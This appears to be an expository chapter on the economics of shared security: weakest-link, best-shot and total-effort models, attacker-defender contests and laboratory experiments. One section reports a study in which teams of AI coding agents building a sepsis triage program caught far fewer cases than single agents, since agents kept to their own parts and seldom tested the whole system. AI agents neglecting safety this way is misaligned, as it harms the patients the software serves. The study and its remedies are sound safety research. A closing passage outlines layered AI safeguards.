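The correction also changes what the model implies for policy. Grossklags and colleagues find that the social optimum is for one player to protect everyone. They suggest that a central planner could appoint the protector, or that a small group could coordinate by other means, such as side payments. With the prices above, the optimum is already an equilibrium, so once the players agree on a protector, no one has to be paid or compelled to keep to the agreement. A planner or side payments become necessary when protection costs more than it is worth to any one player.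 If b were 8, for instance, no player would pay 8 to avoid paying 3 for insurance, although a single protector would save ten players a total of 30.

Agreeing on a protector gets harder as the group grows. If the players have no way to choose one, each may protect with some probability. A player is indifferent between protecting and doing nothing when the chance that all the others do nothing is 20 per cent, because 20 per cent of 5 equals the cost of protecting, which is 1. In a group of two, each player then protects with a probability of 80 per cent, and the chance that no one does is 4 per cent. In a group of ten, each protects with a probability of 16 per cent, and the chance that no one does is 17 per cent. With a hundred players, the figures are 1.6 per cent and 20 per cent. A larger group is therefore more likely to go unprotected, even though one protector would be enough.

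Harrison and Hirshleifer studied the best-shot and weakest-link rules because people in earlier experiments free rode far less than theory predicted. If some goods follow the weakest-link rule, for example, people who contribute to them may be acting in their own interest. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's best-shot game, two players chose one after the other.

In *What Makes an Allocation Fair?* (2002), Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund compared that game with two total-effort games, using 126 students at the University of Wisconsin. The students played 14 rounds in pairs, with changing partners, and bought units of a shared investment at 10 cents each. Acting alone, one member of each pair would have bought nine units and the other eight. When they chose in turn, in theory the first to choose would buy nothing and earn $1.14, and the second would buy eight units and earn $0.35.

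In the last five rounds, 61 per cent of the best-shot games ended in exactly this way, compared with 17 per cent of the total-effort games in which the students also chose in turn. When students chose simultaneously under total effort, 1 per cent of the games ended at the predicted outcome, in which the first player did all the buying. The rule affected who paid much more than it affected the average level of the shared good, which was similar in the three games, at 7.3, 6.6 and 7.2 units.

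In the best-shot games, the first player could leave the work to the second by buying nothing. Members of a large group who all choose at once can't see each other's choices first, so the success of these pairs is only weak evidence that exactly one member of a large group would do the work.

### More checkers and fewer errors caught

In the best-shot model, one player's full effort stops every attack. But human checkers usually miss something, so organisations often assign several people to check the same thing. In an article on nuclear security forces, the political scientist Scott Sagan questioned whether this works. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) expresses his doubt as a short formal model.

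A team of n people independently looks for an error in a system. The error exists with probability α₀, and each person misses it with probability α, so the system fails with probability α₀αⁿ. If it fails, every member pays a penalty B. Keeping the chance of a miss down to α costs a member C(α), which rises as α falls. In equilibrium,

α₀αⁿ⁻¹B = −C′(α).

The left side is the benefit to a member of reducing α slightly, and the right side is the effort the reduction takes. With more colleagues, αⁿ⁻¹ is smaller and the benefit shrinks, because someone else will probably catch the error anyway. Each member therefore works less carefully. Whether the team does better depends on how much each member's care declines.

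Cheng shows that a larger team is more reliable only if the elasticity of the marginal cost is above 1, meaning that when a member's chance of a miss rises by 1 per cent, the cost of reducing it a little further falls by more than 1 per cent. If the elasticity is below 1, adding people makes the system less reliable.

Suppose a reviewer who spends a share t of a day on a document misses a serious error with probability (1 − t)². A full day's work costs the reviewer 4, and an error that gets through costs every reviewer 10. The elasticity is then one half. A reviewer working alone spends 80 per cent of the day and has a 96 per cent chance of catching the error. Two reviewers spend about 42 per cent of a day each, and their joint chance is 88 per cent. Ten spend 8 per cent of a day each and have an 82 per cent chance. The total time is about 0.8 days in all three cases, but one thorough reading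 finds more than ten hurried ones. (Cheng assumes that perfect checking would be infinitely costly. A full day achieves it here, but no reviewer chooses to work that long.)

If instead each extra hour halved a reviewer's chance of a miss, the elasticity would be exactly 1 and the size of the team would make no difference. The chance that all the reviewers miss, if they work independently, would depend only on their total hours, and identical reviewers would supply the same total whatever their number, as in Varian's total-effort result.

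Cheng's result holds only if reviewers choose their own hours and all face the same penalty, whoever was careless. A manager who could see how long each reviewer spent and insist on a full reading would benefit from the extra reviewers. The model also leaves out the possibility that reviewers find the same errors hard to spot, which would make additional reviewers less useful even if they all worked hard.

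### Teams of AI agents

Psychologists use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the same tendency in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by writing files and running commands. They gave a programming job either to one agent or to a team of nine, in which a manager split the job into eight parts and handed one to each of eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same model.

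One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient. The data made it impossible to meet both goals, so each program had to favour one. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five models from Anthropic.

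With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams than for the single agents. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 and 1 for the two least capable models. In a second job, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

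To find out why the teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis job, but the estimated difference was only 4 points among runs alike in these three behaviours. That fits diffusion of responsibility. However, the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so something else may have influenced both the behaviours and the scores. In the news job, the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

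Testing the complete program resembles a best-shot task, because one agent who does it and fixes what it finds can protect the whole project. In Varian's economic models, firms hold back to save money, but these agents mostly kept to the part of the job that the manager had given them. The experiment also can't show whether a team of nine is less safe than a team of three, because the team differed from the single agent in both its size and its division of labour.

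The remedies that worked are nonetheless the ones that follow from the best-shot rule. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the average sepsis score by 26 points compared with an ordinary team, although the results were uneven with two of the models. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close the gap on the sepsis job either.

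The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager and raised the score by 32 points. The specification alone did not lead to more testing of the complete program. It seems to have made the coders more cautious within their own parts, so the two measures probably worked in different ways. In the news job, the combination brought teams to within a few points of single agents with every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

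## Rules between the three, and how to tell which one applies

Under the weakest-link and best-shot rules, extra effort from most contributors adds nothing. Few real goods follow either rule that strictly. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, argue that the pure forms are uncommon among the problems that countries face together. They suspect that even Hirshleifer's island may not be a pure case, because the terrain might let a higher dike provide some benefit on its own.

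One formula, the power mean, covers the three rules and everything between them:

X = ((1/n) · sum of xᵢ^r)^(1/r)

Here n is the number of contributors, and r determines which efforts matter most. X is calculated by raising each effort to the power r, averaging the results, and raising that average to the power 1/r. With efforts of 1, 4 and 9 and r = 2, the squares are 1, 16 and 81, their average is 32.7, and X is the square root of that, 5.72. The largest effort dominates because squaring enlarges it most. When r is negative, the smallest effort dominates because it has the largest reciprocal.

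| r | X for efforts 1, 4 and 9 | Gain in X if the lowest effort rises by 1 | Gain in X if the highest effort rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls without limit | 1 (weakest link) | 1 | 0 |
| −10 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 2.20 | 1.28 | 0.02 |
| approaches 0 | 3.30 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 4.67 (average) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 5.72 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 8.06 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| grows without limit | 9 (best shot) | 0 | 1 |

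At r = 1, X is the total effort divided by n. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) omits the factor 1/n, so r = 1 gives the total itself.

A good is "weaker-link" if the smallest contribution has the largest marginal effect, the second smallest has the next largest, and so on. In a "better-shot" good, the order is reversed. In the power mean, weaker-link goods have r below 1 and better-shot goods have r above 1. Arce and Sandler's examples of weaker-link goods include protecting networked computers against viruses. One of their better-shot examples is the polio vaccine, since the second-best of Salk's and Sabin's vaccines still did some good.

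### Who contributes between the extremes

Take the two firms that share a server worth 10 to Firm 1 and 5 to Firm 2, with effort costing each of them 1 per unit. If r is below 1 and both firms work, each one's last unit of effort must be worth exactly what it costs. A unit from firm i raises X in proportion to xᵢ^(r−1), so v₁x₁^(r−1) must equal v₂x₂^(r−1). It follows that

x₁/x₂ = (v₁/v₂)^(1/(1−r)).

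Firm 1 values the server twice as much as Firm 2 does, so it does 1.4 times as much work at r = −1, four times as much at r = 0.5 and about a thousand times as much at r = 0.9. Varian's predictions are the two ends of this scale, where the firms approach equal work as r falls without limit and Firm 1 does all the work at r = 1.

Cornes and Hartley show more generally that for any r below 1, everyone contributes if any of the good is provided. If r is between 0 and 1, each person's first small contribution adds so much that nobody wants to withhold it. If r is negative, a single contribution of zero reduces X to zero.

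Free riding can return when contributions come in large units. In one of Arce and Sandler's examples, two countries can each contribute zero, one or two units of a weaker-link good, at a cost of 2 per unit. One unit from one country is worth 3 to each of them, and a matching unit from the other raises this only to 4. The second country therefore does better by contributing nothing, so it nets 3 and the first country nets 1. If both gave two units, each would net 4, but either could get 4.5 by cutting back to one.

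The power mean also casts doubt on the expectation that people will reach the best weakest-link equilibrium. Cornes and Hartley's model has a single equilibrium for r below 1, and they work out its limit as r falls without bound. Suppose each member of a group has 12 units to divide between private spending and security, and a member's payoff is their private spending multiplied by X. In the best weakest-link equilibrium, everyone puts 6 units into security. In Cornes and Hartley's limit, each member of a group of n puts in only 12/(n + 1), which is 4 units in a group of two, 2 in a group of five and 1 in a group of eleven.

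The difference arises because, when all members contribute equally, a member who cuts back slightly lowers X by only 1/n of the cut at any finite r, but by the full cut under the exact weakest-link rule. The gain from cutting back is small, though, when r is very low. At r = −100, a member of a pair can gain only about half a per cent by giving less than the other's 6 units. People might not notice such a small gain, so the limit is weak evidence about how they would behave.

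If r is above 1, a small contribution adds very little to a large one, so a member contributes either a substantial amount or nothing. There are usually several equilibria. Cornes and Hartley show that, for one family of payoffs, once r is high enough, every equilibrium has a single contributor, as under best shot.

At lower values of r, more than one person may contribute, but the result can be worse than when only one does. Suppose two people each have 15 units, each person's payoff is X times the square of their private spending, and r is 1.5 (using the formula for X without the 1/n). In one equilibrium, both contribute 3 units and X is 4.76. In another, one person contributes 5 units, the other contributes nothing, and X is 5.

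The value of a contribution can also depend on who makes it. A weighted sum accounts for this by multiplying each effort by a fixed number before adding. *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology* (Caparrós and Finus) gives acid rain as the standard example, where the wind determines how much one country's emissions cuts help another. If an hour of Firm 2's work protected the server as well as three hours of Firm 1's, Firm 2 would have the higher ratio of benefit to cost, 15 against 10. It would do all the work, and reliability would rise from 90 to 93 per cent.

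Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, consider a network in which one user's effort does more than anyone else's to protect everybody. At the social optimum, only that user invests. The user will do as much as the others need only if they pay for it, and such payments are hard to arrange. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that no system of taxes and rewards can always reach the optimum, cover its own costs and keep participation voluntary, because users who stay out still benefit from the security the rest pay for.

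### A chain can be worse than its weakest link

Many systems that need all their parts don't follow the weakest-link rule, although people often use the term for any such system. Suppose a system needs five parts, which fail independently and each work 90 per cent of the time. The chance that all five work is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. With ten parts, it is 35 per cent. Under the weakest-link rule, it would be 90 per cent however many equally good parts the system had.

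The effect of improving a single part also differs. Raising one of the five parts to 99 per cent raises the whole system's reliability to 65 per cent. Under the weakest-link rule, the same improvement would have no effect while the other four parts stayed at 90 per cent.

The two cases differ in whether the parts fail on the same occasions. The sea around Hirshleifer's island rises to the same height everywhere, so any flood that tops a high stretch of dike also tops the lowest one. The system would work 90 per cent of the time if the five parts always failed together, but only 50 per cent of the time if no two of them ever did. If the parts failed independently, the figure would be somewhere in between.

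A chain of independent parts is a weaker-link good, since the worst part matters most but the others matter too. If four parts work 99 per cent of the time and the fifth works 60 per cent of the time, the system works 58 per cent of the time. Raising the worst part's reliability by one percentage point adds 0.96 points to the system's reliability, while raising any other part's by one point adds 0.58.

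### Whose extra effort would change the outcome?

The definitions suggest that we can tell which rule applies by asking whose extra unit of effort would change the outcome. If a unit helps equally whoever supplies it, the rule is total effort. If it helps only when it comes from the person doing the least, the rule is weakest link. If it helps only when it comes from the person doing the most, the rule is best shot. If everyone's unit helps but some people's help more, the good is weaker-link or better-shot when the difference depends on how much people already do, and a weighted sum when it depends on who they are.

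The test can mislead when efforts are equal. If every stretch of a dike is three metres high, adding a metre to any one stretch achieves nothing, and the builders might conclude that nobody's work matters. It therefore helps to ask what one unit less would do as well. Removing a metre from any stretch would endanger the whole island, which shows that the weakest-link rule applies. Under best shot, when efforts are equal, one person's extra unit raises security but one person's cut does not lower it.

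Some goods also have a threshold, and UN DESA (2023) lists these as a separate type. The radio station that Bob and Sally wanted is an example. While contributions are far below its cost, one more unit from either of them changes nothing. Asking about a larger change in effort would show that their contributions do add up.

### Programmers, testers and architects

In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), the Cambridge computer scientists Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore find all three rules in software development. A program's correctness can depend on the most careless programmer, who may introduce a flaw that exposes the whole system. Finding flaws by testing may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. Security can also depend on the best individual effort, and Anderson and Moore's later survey, *Information Security Economics*, gives the security architect's work as an example.

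Drawing on Varian's result about larger groups, they advise software companies to hire more testers and fewer, but more competent, programmers. They also point out that competence is hard to measure.

The practical test supports the advice about competence more clearly than the advice about numbers. Extra care would help from careful programmers as well as from the most careless one, because careful programmers can also make serious mistakes. Writing correct code is therefore closer to a chain of independent parts.

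Suppose a program has ten modules, and each programmer has a 95 per cent chance of writing a module without a serious flaw. The chance that all ten are sound is 60 per cent. If the programmers succeed 98 per cent of the time, it rises to 82 per cent. Hiring half as many of the 95 per cent programmers would leave it at 60 per cent, because they would still have to write all ten modules. A smaller team helps mainly by letting the company hire more selectively.

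Varian's result concerns people who decide for themselves how much to do, so the case for more testers doesn't depend on it. A company pays its testers for their hours, so an extra tester adds to the total as long as they look for flaws that the others would miss. But if the company can't tell how carefully its testers work, each may rely on the others to catch the error, like Cheng's reviewers.

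Anderson (2020) reports in *Economics*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, that by the early 2000s Microsoft had more test engineers than software engineers. That fits the advice, but it doesn't show that employing so many testers made Microsoft's software more secure, and the company may have had other reasons to do so.

### Brooks's objection to the island

Anderson and Moore's later survey, like much of the literature, introduces the weakest link with Hirshleifer's island. Brooks objects that the islanders don't have to accept the protection of the lowest dike, because anyone who wants more can build a dike around all of their own land, including the side that faces their neighbour.

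He works this out for a square island that two people divide into equal halves. Each half has a coastline as long as two sides of the square, and the border between them is as long as one side. The more nervous inhabitant, A, can build a ring three sides long and stay dry even if B builds nothing. If B then wants a dike no higher than A's, B needs to build only along the coast, because A's inner wall already protects the border. B can therefore free ride on A's wall, which the weakest-link rule was supposed to rule out.

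In the usual account, cooperation helps people settle on the best of several equilibria. Brooks's account adds that it can save them from building an unnecessary wall, because A and B build five sides of dike between them when they act separately, while a shared dike around the coast needs only four. But if B cares very little about flooding, a shared dike of a single height may give the two of them a smaller total benefit than A's private ring.

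Brooks finds similar gaps in other examples. Wartime convoys left behind ships with engine trouble, and the *Queen Mary* crossed most of the Atlantic alone, relying on its speed. In the First World War, an enemy could overrun part of a front without the rest collapsing. He dismisses the chain bridge because builders used ropes and later steel cables, whose remaining strands can carry the load if one breaks.

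He is wrong about bridges. The Silver Bridge over the Ohio River hung from chains of steel bars, and when one bar broke in 1967, the bridge fell and killed 46 people. The convoys are also weaker evidence than he suggests, because when a convoy abandons a slow ship, the slowest remaining ship still sets its speed.

His point about the island is sound, but how much it matters depends on the cost of the inner wall. With two inhabitants, a private ring is one and a half times as long as the owner's stretch of coast. If ten people divided the island into equal parallel strips, someone in the middle would need a ring eleven times as long as their coast. Few people would build one, so the weakest-link rule would describe the larger community fairly well.

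Despite this objection, Caparrós and Finus still call the dike the classical case, but they also write that the weakest-link rule basically turns into total effort if people can help with work as well as money. An islander who can work on a neighbour's stretch will go wherever the dike is lowest, so the height of the whole dike then depends on the total work available. To identify the rule, we therefore need to know what the parties can do, including whether they can work on one another's defences or wall themselves off.

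In computing, a barrier between networks works like the inner wall. If the firm with ten offices separates its offices' networks, a break-in at one office need not harm the rest. Anderson, citing work by Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore, observes that when defences bring only private benefits, the weakest-link problem becomes one of "low-hanging fruit". Spammers, for example, don't need any particular person's email account, so they guess passwords until they have taken over enough poorly protected ones.

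## An attacker who chooses where to strike

A spammer who looks for easy passwords reacts to how well people protect their accounts. In the models so far, attacks arrive with a fixed probability, much like the sea around Hirshleifer's island, which doesn't react to the dikes. When an opponent causes the failures, the defender's effort also influences how hard the opponent tries, and where.

### A contest over net effort

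Varian ends his paper with a brief sketch of this case. A defender makes an effort x at a cost of c per unit and gains v if the system works. An attacker makes an effort y at a cost of d per unit and gains w if it fails. The probability that the system works depends on the net effort, x − y, so a unit of attack cancels a unit of defence. The defender's payoff is

P(x − y) · v − cx

and the attacker's is

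(1 − P(x − y)) · w − dy.

Each side also has a maximum effort. Varian's conclusion depends on which side has the lower cost-benefit ratio, c/v or d/w. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up, and the defender makes just enough effort to keep the attacker from trying. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make the maximum effort, and the attacker makes enough effort to keep the defender at that maximum.

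This is plausible, but the mathematics supports only part of it. Varian assumes that the defender's effort has diminishing returns, with each further unit adding less safety. The attacker therefore has increasing returns, because the first units of attack cancel the least useful units of defence and later ones cancel more useful units. An attacker in this position should either do nothing or overwhelm the defence completely.

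In the earlier example, Firm 1 alone supplies 2.30 units of effort to a server worth 10, making the server 90 per cent reliable. Suppose an attacker gains 5 if the server fails and, like the firm, pays 1 per unit of effort. The server always fails if the attack is at least as strong as the defence, so an attack of 2.30 would leave the attacker with 2.70. Giving up would be worth only 0.5, from the 10 per cent chance that the server fails anyway. The attacker therefore does better by attacking, although the firm's better ratio of value to cost would suggest giving up. Giving up is the better choice only if a failure is worth less than about 2.56 to the attacker.

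Above that value, no pair of fixed efforts is stable. If the attacker matched the firm's 2.30, the firm would raise its effort to 4.61. The attacker would match that too, and the firm would go to 6.91, which is more than the attacker's prize. The attacker would then quit, the firm would cut back to 2.30, and the cycle would start again. Each side therefore has a reason to keep its effort unpredictable.

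Varian's other case, in which the defender goes to the limit, has a further problem because the defender's last unit of effort returns less than it costs at the effort levels he gives. The defender would therefore cut back. His comparison of ratios roughly indicates which side has the advantage, but it doesn't predict what either will do.

Leaving the attacker's choices out of the calculation can still lead a firm to spend far too little on security. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker to the Gordon-Loeb model, a standard model of how much a firm should spend on security, in which only the firm makes decisions. With the attacker included, the firm's best level of spending is generally well above the level in the original model. It also jumps at certain points as the system's initial vulnerability changes, so two firms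 with nearly identical systems may be right to spend very different amounts.

### Many targets to hold and one to break

An attacker can strike most systems in more than one place. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) analyses a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. On each front, the defender's chance of holding equals the defender's share of the total effort made there.

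Suppose that holding all the fronts is worth 200 to the defender, that breaking through at least one is worth 40 to the attacker, and that each unit of effort costs either side 1. In equilibrium, both spread their effort evenly across the fronts, and the defender has an 83 per cent chance of holding any given one. With four fronts, its chance of holding them all is 0.833⁴, or 48 per cent. With six, the chance is 33 per cent, and the defender's effort costs as much as it can expect to win. With more than six, the defender sometimes surrenders every front without any effort. With eleven, it does so half the time, even though it has five times as much at stake as the attacker.

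Clark and Konrad let each side decide how much to spend. In *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, Keith Paarporn and Jason Marden instead give the defender a fixed budget X and the attacker a fixed budget Y. Whoever puts more on a target wins it for certain, and the defender wins ties. If there are n targets and the defender must hold them all, the defender's chance of success in equilibrium is

X/(2nY) if X is less than nY, and

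1 − nY/(2X) otherwise.

| Number of targets | Defender's chance with equal budgets | Budget needed for a 50% chance | Budget needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | the attacker's budget | 5 times the attacker's |
| 2 | 25% | 2 times | 10 times |
| 10 | 5% | 10 times | 50 times |
| 100 | 0.5% | 100 times | 500 times |

The defender puts the same random amount on every target, while the attacker picks one target at random and puts everything there. The defender therefore needs n units to raise its defence by one unit on all n targets, while the attacker needs only one unit to raise its attack by the same amount. This disadvantage comes entirely from the defender having to hold every target. If each side were instead trying to win as many targets as possible, equal budgets would give each of them half the targets on average, however many there were.

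The result depends on the assumptions that neither side benefits from unspent money and that the budgets limit only average spending. With ten targets and a budget of 10 for each side, the defender's equilibrium strategy is to defend nothing nine times in ten. The rest of the time, the defender spends between 0 and 20 on every target, for a total of up to 200.

If the budgets were strict limits, an attacker could still put 10 on a random target. The defender could match that at only one of the ten targets, so its chance of winning would be at most 10 per cent. A defender with an equal budget is therefore in a losing position on either assumption. The defender needs 50 times the attacker's budget only if the attacker can save up for occasional, much larger attacks. Under strict limits, ten times would be enough to match the attacker's whole budget at every target and never lose. On both assumptions,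 the budget that the defender needs grows in proportion to the number of targets.

Who has to pay also matters. *How to preempt attacks in multi-front conflict with limited resources* (2022) considers a player with a fixed, already paid-for budget against an opponent who can raise any amount but pays for each unit. The first player is certain to win on every front if its budget is at least half the total value of winning. An opponent who can keep unspent money may decide that fighting isn't worthwhile, whereas Paarporn and Marden's attacker has no other use for its budget.

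The defender has the advantage if the attacker has to win every target. With equal budgets, the same formula with the roles exchanged gives a defender who needs to keep only one of ten targets a 95 per cent chance of success. Some networks combine the two situations. The defender might need to secure every relay on at least one path to get a message through, while the attacker needs to break at least one relay on every path to block it.

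### What attackers did in the laboratory

The attacker's best strategy is to strike every front in Clark and Konrad's model but only one in Paarporn and Marden's, because the two models treat luck differently. In Clark and Konrad's model, each front is a separate lottery, so every additional front gives the attacker another chance. In Paarporn and Marden's, the side that commits more to a target is certain to win it. If the defender protects all targets equally, an attack that fails at one would also have failed at the others, so a second attack of the same size doesn't improve the attacker's chances. This is the earlier distinction between a chain of independent parts and a dike that faces the same flood everywhere.

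In *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* (2010), Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta tested both predictions with 96 students at Purdue University. Each pair of players had four targets. The defender won 200 tokens for holding all four, and the attacker won 40 tokens (80 in half the rounds) for taking at least one. Both lost whatever they spent. Each student played 40 rounds against changing opponents, 20 as attacker and 20 as defender. Half the students played under a lottery rule like Clark and Konrad's, and the others under an auction rule, in which whoever spent more on a target won it.

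Under the auction rule, attackers struck at most one target more than 80 per cent of the time, as predicted. Under the lottery rule, the prediction was that they would strike all four every time, but they did so only 28 per cent of the time and struck just one almost 45 per cent of the time. In a revised version of the paper, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018) report that attackers under the lottery rule struck at most one target more than half the time.

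Attackers earned less by concentrating on one target under the lottery rule. If the defender puts the predicted 16.1 tokens on each target and the prize is 40, the best attack on a single target spends 9.3 tokens and earns 5.4 on average. Spending 3.2 on each of the four earns 7.8. In the experiment, too, students who attacked all four targets earned significantly more. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that attackers may have focused on needing only one success. That would also explain why they looked so skilful under the auction rule, where concentrating on one target was the right strategy.

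| Contest rule and attacker's prize | Attacker's chance of winning, predicted | Attacker's chance of winning, actual | Defender's average payoff, predicted | Defender's average payoff, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | 52% | 51% | 32.2 | 20.6 |
| Lottery, 80 | 74% | 68% | 0 | −14.1 |
| Auction, 40 | 40% | 33% | 40.0 | 36.2 |
| Auction, 80 | 69% | 68% | 0 | 3.9 |

The theory was more accurate about who won than about how they won. Under both rules, a larger prize made attackers spend more and win more often. Both sides tended to overspend, especially under the lottery rule, where attackers spent about 40 per cent more than predicted.

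The defenders, who were students with money at stake, behaved more as the theory predicted. With the smaller prize, they covered all four targets about nine times in ten under either rule. With the larger prize, the theory predicted that they would sometimes surrender by leaving all four targets undefended. They did so 30 per cent of the time under the auction rule, compared with a predicted 37.5 per cent, and 12 per cent of the time under the lottery rule, compared with a predicted 17 per cent.

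So a defender can't safely assume that attackers will find the best strategy. But the students had only 20 rounds as attackers, and people who attack systems for a living have more time to learn that trying every target is worthwhile.

### The weakest target

In the cases so far, one successful attack harms the defender's whole system. When separate people own the targets, an attack may harm only the owner of the target it compromises. Grossklags and colleagues add this case, which they call the weakest-target game, to their model of protection and insurance. The attacker always compromises the player with the lowest protection, or all the players tied for lowest, and leaves everyone else unharmed. The attacker could be the spammer, or a disgruntled employee who knows which of the firm's machines is easiest to damage.

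Here, extra effort protects the player who makes it by sending the attacker to someone else, whereas under the weakest-link rule it is wasted. Every player therefore wants to be slightly better protected than the least protected one, and has no reason to add more protection than that.

The game has an equilibrium only when players randomise, because under any set of fixed choices someone would do better by changing. Suppose the lowest protection level is 0.3. A player at that level can escape the attack by moving to 0.31, and a player at 0.6 is paying for protection that 0.31 would provide just as well. As players overtake one another, protection becomes so expensive that someone does better by dropping to zero and buying insurance. The others can then cut back to almost nothing, and the overtaking starts again.

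For an example, take ten players with an expected loss pL of 5 from an attack and an insurance price c of 3, as before, but let full protection cost b = 4. In the equilibrium that Grossklags and colleagues derive, each player buys insurance and no protection with probability

q = 1 − (c/pL)^(1/(N − 1)),

which is 5.5 per cent here. Otherwise, the player picks a random protection level up to c/b, or 0.75, because anything higher would cost more than insurance. The players together spend an average of 25.5 on protection and 1.7 on insurance, and lose 2.8 to attacks. This comes to 3 per player, exactly what each would have paid if everyone had simply bought insurance.

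The social optimum costs the whole group about 3. One player makes no effort and buys insurance, and the other nine each protect themselves by the smallest amount above zero. Almost all of the 25.5 is therefore wasted, because it determines who suffers the attack and does nothing to prevent it. This is the reverse of free riding, because players protect themselves too much and harm each other by doing so.

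Players gamble more in larger groups because someone else is more likely to be the weakest. The chance that a given player relies on insurance is 40 per cent in a group of two, 5.5 per cent in a group of ten and 0.5 per cent in a group of a hundred.

Few people would volunteer to be the one unprotected player, although the other nine could cover the cost of the insurance by paying 0.33 each. A group can also set up a honeypot, a computer meant for attackers to break into, which draws them away from machines that matter and lets its owners study their methods. This works only if the attacker breaks into the honeypot and stops there. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, point out that some malicious programs can infect both Windows and Linux computers. An attacker with such a program, or several attackers at once, can attack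 more than one victim.

This game makes the severe assumption that protection never stops an attack. Grossklags and colleagues also examine a version in which the attack on the weakest player succeeds with probability 1 − e, where e is that player's protection. If protection costs no more than insurance, it is now an equilibrium for everyone to protect fully, and no attack succeeds. At the earlier prices of 1 for protection and 3 for insurance, full protection costs the group 10.

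Sacrificing one insured player would still be cheaper, at about 3. Full protection becomes the social optimum only when protecting all N players costs less than insuring one. But the calculation includes only the players' own costs. If a compromised computer then sent spam to outsiders, or an attacker choosing among AI models used the weakest one to harm the public, spending 10 to stop every attack might be worthwhile.

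### Learning from attacks

In all these games, the defenders know how strong the defences are and which target is weakest. In practice, the attacker often finds out first. In Böhme and Moore's (2010) iterated weakest link model, a defender learns where the weak points are from the attacks it suffers.

The defender owns an asset that faces 25 possible threats, each with its own defence. The defender knows what the defences cost but can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker. In each round, the defender chooses which defences to add. The attacker, who knows the true costs, then uses the cheapest attack still available if it is profitable. The attack reveals the weakest link, which the defender can fix before the next round.

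Fraud on British payment cards followed this pattern. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but criminals moved to other weak points faster than the banks had expected. They used cloned British cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new checks, and they bought goods remotely, which didn't require a PIN. Many banks responded by giving customers devices that check PINs for online payments.

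In Böhme and Moore's example, the asset is worth $1 million, and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000 and gains the attacker the same amount. The defender expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on. If these estimates are exact, the defender should block the eleven cheapest attacks, because the next one would cost the attacker $26,000, which is more than the attacker would gain. If they are uncertain, the best policy depends on whether the defender can add defences later.

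| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences, one chance to invest | Rounds with an attack | Return on security spending | Initial defences, can add more later | Rounds with an attack | Return on security spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| Moderate (1) | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| High (4) | 0 | 100% | none | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
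| Very high (8) | 0 | 100% | none | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

With moderate uncertainty, a defender who has only one chance to invest adds a twelfth defence as a precaution. A defender who can respond later starts with nine and suffers more attacks, but spends less on unnecessary defences and gets a better return. With high uncertainty, a defender with only one chance spends nothing, because no defence is likely enough to be the right one. In that case, a defender who can wait ends up with more protection.

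Böhme and Moore conclude that some security breaches may be side effects of a sensible strategy of waiting. They acknowledge that their model counts only the defender's own costs. A bank that waits to see where fraud occurs before investing in security may leave customers and shops to bear part of the loss, so the bank's best policy may be the wrong one for society.

Waiting also does fairly little harm in the example. One attack reduces the asset's value by 2.5 per cent, and the defender always notices it and can close the gap. If the first success could destroy the asset, or if the attacker could stay hidden for years, the defender would gain little by letting attacks reveal the weak points. Even in the original setting, waiting is less attractive when defences require a large initial investment, which leads a moderately uncertain defender to build more protection at the start.

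Defenders can learn where a system is weak in other ways. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds a stage before the software's release, in which secure engineering reduces the developer's uncertainty about its flaws and makes attacks more expensive. *Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber* (2018) extends the model to insurance. An insurer sees claims from many firms, so it can tell the others what an attack on one firm revealed, and they can fix the same weakness without being attacked themselves.

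## Which rule fits layered AI safeguards

AI developers also face attackers who choose where to strike, and they defend their models with several layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three for a model with advanced hacking abilities: refusals trained into the model, classifiers (programs that sort content, here into harmful and harmless) that screen its use, and a later search for signs of misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists similar layers for Claude Fable 5 and calls the approach "defense in depth". Anthropic accepts that no layer is perfect, but expects the combination to make the model very difficult to misuse.

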